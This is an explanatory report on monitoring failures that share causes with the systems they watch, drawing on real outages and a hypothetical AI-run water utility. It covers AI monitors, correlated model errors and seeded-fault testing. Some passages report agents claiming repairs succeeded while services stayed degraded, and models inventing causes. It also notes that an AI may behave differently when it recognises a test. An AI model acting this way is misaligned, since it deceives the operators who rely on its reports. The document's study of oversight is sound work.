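An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first customer errors, but Cloudflare needed almost three hours to stop distributing the file. One reason was that the errors came and went. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so the query, which ran every five minutes, could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the whole network recovered or failed accordingly. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on separate equipment, went down at the same time. Near-simultaneous failures are a clue to a shared cause, but the status page failure was unrelated.

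A record of each machine's error rate and the file it was using would probably have shortened the search, because it would have shown that errors started with each bad file and stopped with each good one. If the record had also named the part of the database that built each file, engineers could have traced the bad files to the new permissions.

Cloudflare was also running two versions of its traffic software. The newer version returned errors, while the older one returned none but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used this score to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. A monitor that counted only errors would have missed the older version's failure.

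Cloudflare's fixes include checking its own files as strictly as files from customers, and adding more switches that can turn off a feature everywhere. Such a switch could have ended this outage sooner, but it also affects every site at once, so it needs the same checks. Sending each file to a small part of the network five minutes before the rest would probably have caught this fault, because the software crashed as soon as it read the file.

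### What to compare between sites

Operators need a map of what each site needs to keep working, which may differ from the dependencies listed in its design documents. The water company's documents list the control gateways and the demand forecast. A month of network records might also show that all three sites contact a name server, a clock service, a login service and a supplier's licence server. Dependencies shared by every site deserve attention first, since each could cause a common-cause failure.

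Network records miss anything a site uses only in an emergency, suppliers' own suppliers, and what Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without approval or documentation. If an engineer at each site pastes alarms into the same public chatbot to decide what to do, the three sites share a dependency that appears on no map. Thapa and colleagues count everything needed to build and run an AI as part of its supply chain, including training data, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. A company can ask its suppliers for a list of these, then check the list by disconnecting one dependency at a time during a quiet period.

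The map also has to change when the system does. Moving Teams to the other gateway made two services share servers they did not normally share. During the Cloudflare outage, most customers who were not already logged in could not reach their control panel, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that had also failed. Customers who planned to respond to the outage by changing their settings therefore depended on that service too.

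Spare capacity is meaningful only if the operator calculates it for the loss of a whole site. The water company can pump 1,200 cubic metres an hour and supplies 900, which leaves a quarter of its capacity spare. If it lost one site, it could pump only 800 and could not maintain that supply. With n equal sites, the load must stay below (n − 1)/n of total capacity, which is 67% for three sites and 90% for ten. The company should recalculate this after every failure or change of route, using the highest demand expected that day, because a transfer that is safe at 1 a.m. may be dangerous at 5 p.m.

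Microsoft might have missed the danger even with this calculation. The defect made the servers fail at a load they should have handled, so their real capacity was lower than their nominal capacity. Only a load test on the same kind of server, with the same mix of traffic, could have measured the real capacity.

Onset times are useful only if they are precise. If each site reports every five minutes, two failures three minutes apart can appear simultaneous, and a failure caused by load transferred from one site to the other can be mistaken for a bad update that hit both at once. The company should record to the second when a reading first crosses its limit, and keep the clocks at all sites synchronised.

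Differences in software version between sites can help confirm the cause of a failure. If only the first site has a new forecast model and only that site starts pumping too little, the model is the likely cause. If all three sites have the new model, the company has no site running the old one for comparison. Keeping one site a version behind provides that comparison, and often a site that still works, but leaves that site without the latest security fixes.

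Differences in software versions may not explain the order in which sites fail. At Microsoft, a shared update had made the servers vulnerable months earlier, but they failed as traffic reached them. Operators should therefore look for both the route by which a failure spread and the underlying weakness that allowed it, even when the first one they find seems to explain the failure.

### Losing the AI provider

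If the AI at all three sites runs on one provider's computers, all three can be affected when the provider stops answering, answers too slowly, suspends the account or installs a version that behaves differently. The water company can monitor the age of the last valid setting at each site. If new settings are due every five minutes, a setting more than ten minutes old at one site suggests a local connection problem, while settings that old at all three suggest a problem with the provider. The company should also record the model version with every setting, because a changed model can send wrong settings on time.

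The pumps' behaviour without new settings matters just as much. Suppose they keep the last setting and the provider fails just before the morning peak, when each site is pumping 150 cubic metres an hour. Customers soon draw 300 an hour, and storage has to supply the other 150. The 400 cubic metres above the fire reserve then last two hours and 40 minutes, which would have been enough for the Gemini failure of February 2026 but not for an outage as long as Microsoft's. Float switches would be safer if they work without the provider.

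Software should also distinguish a missing answer from a real one. The zeros from Cloudflare's older software looked like ordinary scores, so customers' rules acted on them. If the water company's software turned a missing pump speed into a zero, losing the provider would stop every pump.

A backup provider may depend on the same cloud as the first provider, or even the same underlying model. It may also lack the capacity to serve everyone who switches at once. Suppose two providers can each handle 70 units of work and each carries 50. If one fails and all its customers move to the other, the second provider faces 100 units and may fail too, so the switch itself can spread the failure.

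AI services also depend on suppliers. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that during the November outage, OpenAI recorded errors in the tool that connects its AI to Microsoft 365, and Anthropic said that many requests to its mail, calendar and search tools failed. An agent that needed a maintenance calendar in Microsoft 365 before starting work could have lost access to it even though the AI model was running normally.

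### Who can see across companies

When a company's rented AI develops a fault, the company often can't tell whether the mistake was its own or the provider's. Reports from other customers can settle this quickly. Suppose 40 water companies use the same model, and each has one serious control fault a month from unrelated causes. The expected number of faults across all 40 in any ten minutes is 40 × 10/43,200, or about 0.009. Two companies would report faults in the same ten minutes by coincidence about twice a year, but three would do so about once in 140 years. Three reports would therefore be strong evidence of a fault on the provider's side, unless a storm or power cut had hit all three companies.

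The provider has the widest view of its own service, but it may be slow to tell customers what it knows, as Google was in June 2025. Websites that collect users' complaints are independent of the provider, but they can be late too. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, says that American complaints to Downdetector began to climb at about 17:30 UTC on 12 November. Microsoft dates the start of the impact to 16:20, so the rise came about 70 minutes into a collapse that took less than two hours.

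Users can also blame the wrong company. Kehoe, who works for Downdetector's owner, reports that complaints about Google's Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level, probably because messages to Outlook users bounced and the senders suspected their own service. Outside measurements were more useful for ruling out causes. Signals took no longer than usual to cross the wider internet, which pointed to a fault inside Microsoft's own systems, but only Microsoft could count the failed servers.

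A useful alert can be short and does not need customer data or complete logs. It should include the time of the first symptom, accurate to the second, the function that failed, the supplier and version, the latest change, and any response that helped. If an agent was involved, the alert should also identify the account it used, because OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing credentials. The companies should agree on the format beforehand and send alerts to teams that are staffed 24 hours a day.

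Companies may hesitate to report early because a report could be wrong, embarrass them or show an attacker which weakness to try. Regulators could require reports from the most important suppliers. Kehoe notes that EU financial regulators and the British Treasury have already named Microsoft a critical provider to the financial sector, but hospitals and city governments rely on it too.

Automatic responses to shared alerts also carry a risk. If one false alert made all 40 water companies suspend their AI, they would all need their fallbacks at the same time. An alert from outside should therefore prompt staff to check their own sites and make sure the fallback is ready.

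Even a late warning can help companies in other time zones. Complaints in Japan peaked at about 9 a.m. on Friday, seven hours and 40 minutes after the outage began. A Japanese operator who got a clear alert when it began would have had most of the night to arrange another way of sending urgent messages.

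## Does the monitoring fail together with what it watches?

An outside alert is most valuable when a company's own alarms have stopped working. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, worked for almost an hour and a half without alarms and did not know it. The blackout that followed left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

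### The silent control room

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official investigation, *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs the failure minute by minute. The alarm program got stuck while processing one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The program was conventional software, and no AI was involved.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm program stalls soon afterwards |
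| 14:41 | The main server fails, and its programs move to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three high-voltage lines touches a tree and fails |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more lines touch trees and fail |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
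| About 16:06 | Failures begin to cascade through the grid |

The operators took the silence to mean that nothing had changed. Their other software was still collecting accurate data, so they could have found the failed lines by searching through many screens, but they had no reason to. At 14:32, a neighbouring power company phoned about a line that had briefly gone out of service. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it, and the operator dismissed the report.

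The backup server was a separate machine, but it took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff received automatic pages about both servers but did not tell the control room. When they restarted the main server, a diagnostic check showed every program running, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms were arriving again. Paper charts on the control-room wall kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurement, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

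The regional grid coordinator should have been a second line of defence. Its analysis software was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04 for an unrelated reason. An analyst had switched off its automatic start while fixing a problem and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. After colleagues noticed, the software still did not work for another hour because it lacked data about a different failed line.

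### Locked out by the same failure

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 also disabled the means of repairing it. According to Facebook (2021), someone doing routine maintenance issued a command to measure the spare capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres, but the command disconnected the whole backbone. A program that checks such commands should have stopped it but had a bug. Facebook's account does not mention AI.

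Facebook's name servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find the company, then made the outage worse. They run at several locations, and each location withdraws from the internet if it cannot reach the data centres. This is sensible when one location loses its connection, because the others can answer in its place. That day every location lost its connection at once, so they all withdrew, although the name servers still worked.

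Without the name servers, many of the internal tools that engineers use to investigate outages stopped working. Facebook's separate "out-of-band" route into its equipment, meant for emergencies, was down too. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security designed to keep intruders out also slowed the engineers down. Facebook considers the tighter security worth a slower recovery, since intruders are a daily threat and such an outage is rare.

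### What a monitor can share with its target

At FirstEnergy the alarms and their backup shared a program, and at Facebook the service and the repair tools shared a network. The water company could look for shared parts of these kinds:

| Shared part | How both can fail at the water company | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A power cut stops the pumps and the alarm computer | A battery for the alarm computer |
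| Network | A severed cable cuts off the pumps and the alarms about them | A second route over the mobile phone network |
| Login system | Staff cannot sign in to the pump controls or the alarm screen | An emergency account that works offline |
| Clock | The clock runs an hour slow, so hour-old readings look current to the AI and the alarm | A second time source |
| Sensors | A stuck gauge gives the AI and the alarm the same safe level | A float switch with its own wiring |
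| Software | A faulty update crashes the controller and the alarm program | Different products, or updates a week apart |
| Staff | One engineer misunderstands the pumps and sets both the AI's limit and the alarm's limit too high | A second engineer who works out the alarm limits separately |
| AI model | A model misreads a log while repairing a fault, and misreads it again while checking the repair | A fixed rule or a different model for the check |

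The last row describes a risk that is new with AI. A company may buy a repair agent and a monitoring agent from two suppliers and find that both agents run on the same model.

Separation brings its own risks, since an emergency account that works offline gives intruders another way in. The company therefore has to store the account's credentials securely and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it. Separation can also be lost through the gradual drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe. An engineer at the water company might move the alarm program to the AI's server to save money, and nothing would look different until that server failed and the alarm program stopped with it.

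Drills can reveal parts that the monitoring shares with the system it watches, but only if they take those parts offline. Facebook had long practised losing a service, a data centre or a whole region, which helped it restart safely, but it had never practised losing its backbone network.

### Alarms that go off when data stop

An ordinary alarm goes off only when it receives a message, so it is silent both when the plant is healthy and when the alarm is broken. A regular message, called a heartbeat, lets operators tell these cases apart. A second program, called a watchdog, waits for the heartbeat and raises an alarm if it does not arrive.

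NERC built this idea into *TOP-010-1(i)*, one of its standards for the North American grid. Under the standard, NERC asks grid operators for evidence that a watchdog notifies them when their alarm software fails. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), the watchdog may be part of the same monitoring system, and NERC removed the word "independent" from a draft for clarity. But the watchdog must not fail at the same time as the alarm software. An operator can show this more easily if the two run on separate computers.

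A heartbeat shows only that the part sending it works. FirstEnergy's alarm program had stopped producing alarms but still passed a check that it was running, and in Microsoft's gray failures, heartbeats bypassed the faulty connection. A better heartbeat is a test alarm that travels the whole path. Every minute, the water company could feed in a false reading labelled as a test, which should pass through the alarm software and reach the watchdog as an alarm. If FirstEnergy had done this, with an alert after three missing test alarms, its operators would have known by about 14:20 that their alarms had stopped working, some 45 minutes before the first of the three lines failed.

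Waiting until three messages in a row are missing prevents most false alerts. If the network loses one message in 1,000, alerting on every loss would produce 1.4 false alerts a day. Three losses in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,900 years if losses were independent. But a busy network tends to lose several messages together, so false alerts would be more frequent than that.

A drop in the number of alarms can also be a clue that the alarm system has failed. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) faults the operators for not recognising the failure even though no new alarm had arrived for more than 90 minutes. If a control room normally gets ten alarms an hour at random times, the chance of getting none is 0.7% (e^−5) over 30 minutes and about three in ten million (e^−15) over 90 minutes. A company that has cut its alarms to one a day, as site reliability engineers recommend,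 can learn little from a gap of this length, so it needs test alarms even more.

Individual readings need a similar check. NERC suggests marking data on the operator's screen when a value is out of range, has not updated within a set time, or was typed in by hand to replace a measurement. The timestamp should come from the sensor, because if the receiving computer adds it, an old value that a faulty program keeps resending will look new. The water company can also set an alarm for a reading that stops varying, because real pressure fluctuates slightly as customers open and close taps. A pressure that stays the same to the last decimal for ten minutes probably comes from a frozen program, like the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts.

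The watchdog can fail too, and so can a second watchdog added to check the first. The last check has to be a person who will notice when an expected message doesn't arrive. For instance, the watchdog could message the duty manager at eight every morning, and she would phone the control room if nothing came.

### A second measurement from outside

A neighbouring company could detect the trouble in Ohio because it had its own instruments at the other end of a shared line. Facebook's disappearance was also visible from outside. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* compares it to someone pulling the cables from the data centres all at once. Cloudflare could see the failing name servers and withdrawn routes, but only Facebook could find the cause, which was in its internal network.

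The water company could give a few of its pressure loggers their own batteries and mobile connections, and have another firm collect the readings. It would also need a rule for when an outside report conflicts with its own monitoring, because FirstEnergy's operator trusted his own silent alarm system over a phone call. Staff should suspect the company's monitoring first, send a test alarm, and dismiss the outside report only if the test alarm arrives.

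### What sharing does to the odds

Suppose two monitors each miss 1 failure in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 failure in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same stuck sensor. Both then miss 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of all failures for that reason. Each also misses another 0.009 for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of cases. In total, both monitors miss 0.001081 of failures, or about 1 in 925, which is almost 11 times as many as when their misses are independent.

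| Arrangement | Calculation | Failures that every monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two monitors, no shared misses | 0.01² | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two monitors, a tenth of misses shared | 0.001 + 0.009² | 1 in 925 |
| Three monitors, a tenth of misses shared by all | 0.001 + 0.009³ | 1 in 999 |
| Two monitors, a hundredth of misses shared | 0.0001 + 0.0099² | 1 in 5,050 |

A third monitor of the same kind hardly helps, because it relies on the same stuck sensor. Removing most of the shared causes of failure makes the pair more than five times better. A company that can afford one more device should therefore usually buy a separate sensor for an existing monitor.

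Even unrelated failures can coincide if they last long enough, as they did in 2003. Suppose each of two monitors breaks down once a year. If staff notice within four hours, each is down 0.05% of the time, and both are down together for an average of seven seconds a year. If a breakdown goes unnoticed for 30 days, each is down 8.2% of the time, and both are down together for an average of 59 hours a year. Heartbeats reveal a broken monitor and so shorten the time in which a second one can break.

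### How well AI detects and diagnoses faults

AI monitors could notice failures that nobody has written an alarm for. A language model can read free-text logs, compare them with recent changes and connect several weak signals, as the software that flagged the Hugging Face intrusion did. Tests in IT operations give some idea of how reliable such monitors are, although most of these tests measure diagnosis and repair rather than detection.

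ITBench and AIOpsLab, both from 2025, were early tests on live systems. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), agents completed only 13.8% of the reliability tasks in ITBench's first results. *RIVA* (2026) describes AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research, as covering detection, location, diagnosis and repair. Scores on their successors are much higher. Tian and colleagues report that agents correctly diagnosed up to 72.6% of the faults in *SREGym*.

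These tests differ too much for the scores to form a trend. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 of them and reports that AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, while ITBench accepts it if the alert has cleared. FirstEnergy's frozen alarm program would have passed a test of that kind. *Incident-Arena*'s own test has 20 tasks on realistic business applications. It checks each repair under continuing traffic and again after a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and it fails agents that change things outside the task. The best agent passed 64.3% of its attempts.

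One of the most common mistakes in that test was a failure of monitoring. In 756 of 1,948 failed attempts, the agent announced success while the service was still performing badly, so an agent should not be the only judge of its own repair. More computing effort helped only a little: across eight models, going from the lowest to the highest setting raised the pass rate from 39.2% to 43.8% and multiplied the cost by 2.3.

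A correct diagnosis can also rest on weak evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) replays 754 recorded cases with 57 types of fault and scores the evidence an agent collects as well as its answer. Fu and colleagues report that agents on this test named the right cause in 76% of cases but had an "evidence-closure rate" of 38%. On ORCA-bench, another test they cite, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. An operator who gets a plausible explanation without evidence may spend the first half hour of an incident checking the wrong pump.

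Noticing a fault is different from explaining one, because a monitor must also not raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Of the 13 tests, only ORCA-bench fully includes cases where doing nothing is correct. It has 195 of them, and AIOpsLab has some. The other tests cannot be used to measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy system.

In the test by Tian and colleagues, nobody tells the agent that a fault has begun. Every two minutes, it has to decide whether one has, using telemetry and the output of 44 conventional alarm rules. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of the alarms could have come from more than one active fault. This setup is closer to real monitoring, though the agents' low scores reflect failed repairs as well as missed faults. The test also shows how an AI monitor can depend on older ones. If the alarm rules stalled as FirstEnergy's did,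 an agent that relied mainly on them would receive no alarms and could take that to mean nothing was wrong.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

If a second model checks the first, the value of the check depends on how often both are wrong together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

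The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The arithmetic above requires the chance that both are wrong, so the 60% cannot be used there as the share of misses common to both models. An alarm usually has only two possible answers, fault or no fault, so two models that both miss a fault always agree.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a measure closer to what an operator needs. They take the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, count how often both give the same wrong answer, and subtract how often this would happen by chance. They tested all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten sets of questions and found more shared failure than chance would explain.

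They also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They measured how similar pairs of answers were by compressing them together with file compression, because texts with common patterns take up less space together. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared failure and the most different pairs 0.086, about 48% less. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no effect, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139. So two models that phrase a diagnosis differently, or even disagree in discussion, are not necessarily independent. The result is an association, so it does not prove that swapping models would halve the shared failures of any particular pair.

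Voting does not remove shared mistakes either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of 15 models got only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so acting on an alarm from any one model might catch more problems, but it would also raise more false alarms. If 15 monitors each raised a false alarm on 1% of checks, independently, 14% of checks would produce at least one.

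Confidence may be just as poor a guide. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared models from two companies on 46 questions and found that when both gave the same wrong answer, they often both gave it with high confidence. With so few questions, this result is only suggestive.

All these measurements come from exam questions rather than telemetry. Models may share fewer errors when they read pump data, or they may share more because public examples of rare plant failures are scarce. The review *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) lists a false assumption shared by several agents as one of the failures designers should guard against.

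### A different model, a simple rule or a person

Whether an AI monitor is worth having depends on which extra failures it catches. Suppose the water company has 100 failures a year, of which 80 have ordinary causes and 20 come from its repair agent misreading the logs. Its fixed rules catch 50 of the 80 and 10 of the 20. Adding an AI monitor built on the repair agent's own model raises those numbers to 72 and 11. The total rises from 60 to 83, but only one of the 23 extra catches is a failure caused by the agent. If the company bought the monitor to supervise the agent, the total would badly mislead it.

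A different model would probably catch more of the agent's mistakes, though the evidence suggests it would still miss some. Tieman and Markou propose comparing whole configurations, including instructions, memory and tools, not just models. For the water company, this means giving the monitor different information as well as a different model. If it reads only the repair agent's summary, it can miss whatever the agent left out. It should query the pumps itself, preferably through separate sensors.

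A simple rule does not share a language model's misconceptions. For example, a rule that compares the flows in and out of a water main could raise an alarm if more than a tenth of the water is missing for five minutes. It would detect a large burst even if an agent persuasively explained the low pressure as high demand. The rule also gives the same result for the same readings every time, whereas AI systems can respond differently to identical inputs, as Rao and colleagues note. However, it catches only the failures its author thought of, and it still needs working flow meters. Rules therefore suit the few failures the company most needs to catch, for the same reason that engineers keep protection separate from control, and an AI monitor can search for the rest.

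People can find information that no monitor has. They can phone a neighbouring company, remember that a contractor is digging in the high street, or walk to the tank and look inside. They also still seem to be much better than automated methods at repairing faults safely. Fu and colleagues cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, against 17.9% for the best automated method. That test measured repair, so it does not show that people notice faults more often.

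How to divide monitoring between software and people is still an open question, according to Rao and colleagues, who held three workshops with experts in 2025. Part of the difficulty is that a person can also stop checking independently and start relying on the AI. Suppose an AI monitor misses 1 failure in 100, and an operator who studies the raw readings misses 1 in 10. If she always studied them, the two together would miss about 1 failure in 1,000, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. If she accepts the AI's "all normal" nine times out of ten without looking at the readings, together they miss 0.01 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0091, or about 1 in 110, which is hardly better than the AI alone. The company could hide the AI's assessment until she has recorded her own. Doing this for every reading would take too long, but it could be done for a few randomly chosen readings on each shift and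 for every reading that an outside caller disputes.

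## How can anyone show that the monitoring is sufficient?

An operator can give its monitors separate sensors, models and power supplies and still not know whether they catch enough. No monitoring catches everything, so "sufficient" needs a definition that someone can test. Monitoring is sufficient for a named failure if it meets four limits that the operator has set in advance:

- It misses no more than a stated share of cases (the tolerated miss rate).
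- Its alarm comes early enough to prevent serious harm.
- Staff can check all its alarms, including the false ones.
- The monitor itself is working when the failure happens.

The tolerated miss rate depends on how often the failure happens and how often the operator can accept it going unnoticed. If the water company's AI pumps too little water ten times a year, and the company accepts one unnoticed case in ten years, the monitoring can miss at most 1 case in 100.

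This definition covers only failures that someone has listed. The list can be incomplete, just like a list of alarms or unsafe commands, so an operator that claims its monitoring is sufficient should publish the list with the claim.

### A coverage table

A coverage table lists each failure, the monitor that should catch it, and the evidence that it does. In this invented example for the water company, the evidence comes from seeded faults, which are failures that staff introduce to test whether the monitoring reports them.

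| Failure | Monitor | Tolerated miss rate | When the alarm has to come | Seeded faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI pumps too little, although the demand forecast is right | Tank alarm | 1% | Two hours before the tank reaches its fire reserve | 300 of 300 |
| The forecast shows half the real demand | Tank alarm | 1% | Two hours before the tank reaches its fire reserve | 0 of 5 |
| A main bursts and the AI speeds up the pump | Comparison of flows into and out of the main | 1% | Within 10 minutes | 30 of 30 |
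| A pump's speed limit rises without approval | Hourly comparison with the approved settings | 5% | Within two hours | 60 of 60 |
| The manual switch stops working | Override drill every three months | 5% | Within a day | Not tested |

The table shows that the alarm can miss a falling tank level when the forecast is wrong. The alarm's software uses the pump's flow and the forecast demand to calculate how long the tank will last. If the forecast is 150 cubic metres an hour but actual demand is 300, the AI pumps 150 and the software calculates that the level is steady. But the tank is losing 150 cubic metres an hour, so the 400 cubic metres above the fire reserve run out in two hours and 40 minutes. If the software used the measured fall in the level instead, the alarm would go off after 40 minutes.

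A list of alarms would not have revealed this gap, because the tank alarm is on the list and works when the forecast is right. The manual switch also has a gap, which is clear without a test. If the switch breaks just after a drill, staff may not notice for three months. The company could send a harmless test signal through it every day.

### How much a seeded fault proves

The flow comparison has caught all 30 simulated bursts, but 30 tests are too few to show that it misses only 1% of bursts. If a monitor misses a share p of failures, the chance that it catches all of n simulated failures is (1 − p)^n. A monitor that misses 5% of bursts would still catch 30 out of 30 about one time in five.

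Statisticians usually rule out any miss rate p that would make n tests without a miss less than 5% likely. The cutoff is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is p ≈ 3/n. Thirty tests without a miss support a miss rate of at most 10%, 60 support 5% and 300 support 1%. If the monitor misses one fault, the company needs about 475 tests to support 1%.

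The formula assumes that seeded faults resemble real ones. Suppose engineers simulate only sudden bursts, but a fifth of real bursts start as slow leaks that the flow comparison never detects. Even if it detects all 300 simulated bursts, it could still miss about 21% of real ones. Microsoft had a similar problem before its November 2026 outage, because most of its tests used weaker servers than those the defect affected most.

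Testing a monitor on the same fault 300 times does not show that the monitoring is sufficient. If the monitor uses a fixed rule, the repeats add no information, and if it uses a language model, they show only how consistently it handles that fault.

The choice of faults can also go wrong in less obvious ways. Rao and colleagues report that experts at their workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people treat it as a target. A team that has to catch 300 known faults may adjust the alarm to those faults, so someone else should keep a separate set secret from the team. The experts also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. At the water company, an engineer can fake a low tank reading in seconds, but imitating a forecast model that gets slightly worse every week takes much more work, so the tests may leave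 out gradual faults like that.

Faking readings is cheap and fast, but it tests only the software. Opening a hydrant to imitate a burst main also tests the flow meters and the network, but it wastes water, and the company cannot do it hundreds of times. A sensible plan might use hundreds of false readings and a few dozen hydrant tests, and report the results separately.

Operators also have less freedom to test than researchers do. Thapa and colleagues point out that research often assumes offline evaluation and controlled test environments, while infrastructure has to keep running, which leaves limited time for testing. At one test a day, 300 tests take ten months. If the supplier changes the model after five months, half the results will come from a monitor that is no longer in use. The operator would have to repeat those tests or show that the change could not have affected the results.

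An AI may behave differently when it recognises a test, so seeded faults should arrive at irregular times and through the same channels as real readings. The label that identifies these faults to staff as tests should be kept where the AI cannot read it.

### Results from deliberate failures

Fault injection is the practice of introducing faults on purpose. In chaos engineering, engineers do this to live services by switching off servers or cutting connections, within limits, and checking whether the service keeps working. Facebook had run many successful drills of this kind before its 2021 outage, but they did not reveal the failure that caused it because none of them had included it.

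The AI agents' scores in the test by Tian and colleagues reflect failed repairs as well as missed faults, so they are not miss rates. An operator could measure a monitor's miss rate by running the same sixty or so faults and counting only whether an alarm went off in time. If the monitor caught all of them, that would support a miss rate of at most about 5%.

The same formula applies to false alarms. A monitor that stayed silent in all 195 of ORCA-bench's healthy cases could still have a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. At one check every five minutes, that rate would produce about 1,600 false alarms a year at a single site. To show that a monitor raises few enough false alarms for continuous use, an operator needs thousands of healthy cases. These can come from the operator's own records if someone has confirmed that nothing was wrong.

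No operator of AI-controlled infrastructure seems to have published a miss rate from seeded faults in its own plant or service.

### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Seeded faults test a monitor only on failures that engineers thought of. An operator can estimate how many real incidents went unreported by comparing the reports of two monitors, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second.

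Suppose one monitor detects 40 incidents in a year and another detects 30, with 20 incidents in common. The first monitor therefore detected two thirds of the second one's incidents (20 of 30). If it also detected two thirds of all incidents, there were 60 in total (40 ÷ 2/3). The two monitors detected 50 different incidents between them, so they missed about 10. With such small numbers, the margin of error is about 10 either way, so they may have missed anywhere from none to 20.

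This works only if one monitor finding an incident doesn't change the chance that the other finds it too. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If 20 further incidents involved a stuck sensor that both monitors rely on, neither would find them, and the estimate would still be 60, although the true total would be 80.

The same error can occur without a shared sensor, because some incidents are easier to notice than others. Suppose there are 40 obvious incidents and 40 subtle ones, and each monitor catches 90% of the obvious and 10% of the subtle. Each finds 40 incidents, and about 33 of these are found by both. The estimate is then 40 × 40/33, or about 48, when there were 80. An operator should therefore make separate estimates for different kinds of incident and treat each one as a minimum, unless the two monitors specialise in different incidents. In that case the overlap shrinks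 and the estimate becomes too high.

Customer complaints, a supplier's records or a manual inspection can serve as the second monitor. The water company could pick 100 quiet hours at random and have an engineer study the raw readings from each. If she found no incident, up to 3% of all quiet hours, or about 260 hours a year, could still contain one. Someone also has to decide what counts as an incident. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, the confirmed answers needed to check a deployed AI often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist.

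### When most alarms are false

A monitor can catch nearly every unsafe action and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an AI takes a million actions and 10 of them are unsafe. A monitor that detects 99% of unsafe actions will catch about 10. If it also flags 0.1% of the safe ones, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 100 will be real.

| In a million actions | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
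|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Safe | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly the AI takes a million actions. The water company's AI chooses 864 pump settings a day, so it would need more than three years to reach a million, and staff would get less than one alarm a day. If a cloud provider's agents took a million actions every day, staff would have 1,010 alarms a day to check. At five minutes each, checking them would take 84 hours a day, or more than ten people on eight-hour shifts.

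A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirms 99% of the real ones and rejects 99% of the false ones, staff receive about 10 real alarms and 10 false ones. The two checks together catch 98% of unsafe actions, slightly fewer than the first check alone. This assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true of two language models given the same log.

The base rate, here 10 unsafe actions in a million, is usually the least certain of these numbers. If only 1 action in a million is unsafe, 1 alarm in 1,000 is real. An operator with no record of unsafe actions should work out the alarm load for several rates before promising that staff can handle it.

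The calculation should also include how staff respond to alarms. If staff have learned to close half of all alarms without looking, a monitor that detects 99% of faults leads to action on fewer than half of them. Staff can also explain away a real alarm, as OpenAI's responders did in June 2026. In the coverage table, the company should count a fault as caught only if someone responded correctly.

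### How often to test the monitor

A monitor that has failed silently will miss everything until somebody discovers the failure. If it fails λ times a year on average and staff test it every T years, each failure will go unnoticed for an average of T/2 years. The monitor is therefore not working for about λ × T/2 of the time.

A monitor that fails once in ten years has a failure rate λ of 0.1 per year. If it is tested once a year, it is unavailable 0.1 × 1/2, or 5%, of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.1 × 1/24, or 0.4%, and weekly tests reduce it to 0.1%. The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, that staff repair the monitor at once, and that testing does no damage.

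It also assumes that the test reveals every fault, which is often wrong. Pressing a button on the alarm panel, for example, would not reveal a broken sensor. Suppose a monthly test finds 90% of the ways the monitor can fail, and the other 10% stay hidden until the company replaces the monitor after ten years. If the hidden faults occur at a rate of 0.01 a year, they make the monitor unavailable for 0.01 × 10/2, or 5%, of the time. Testing every month is then no better than one complete test a year.

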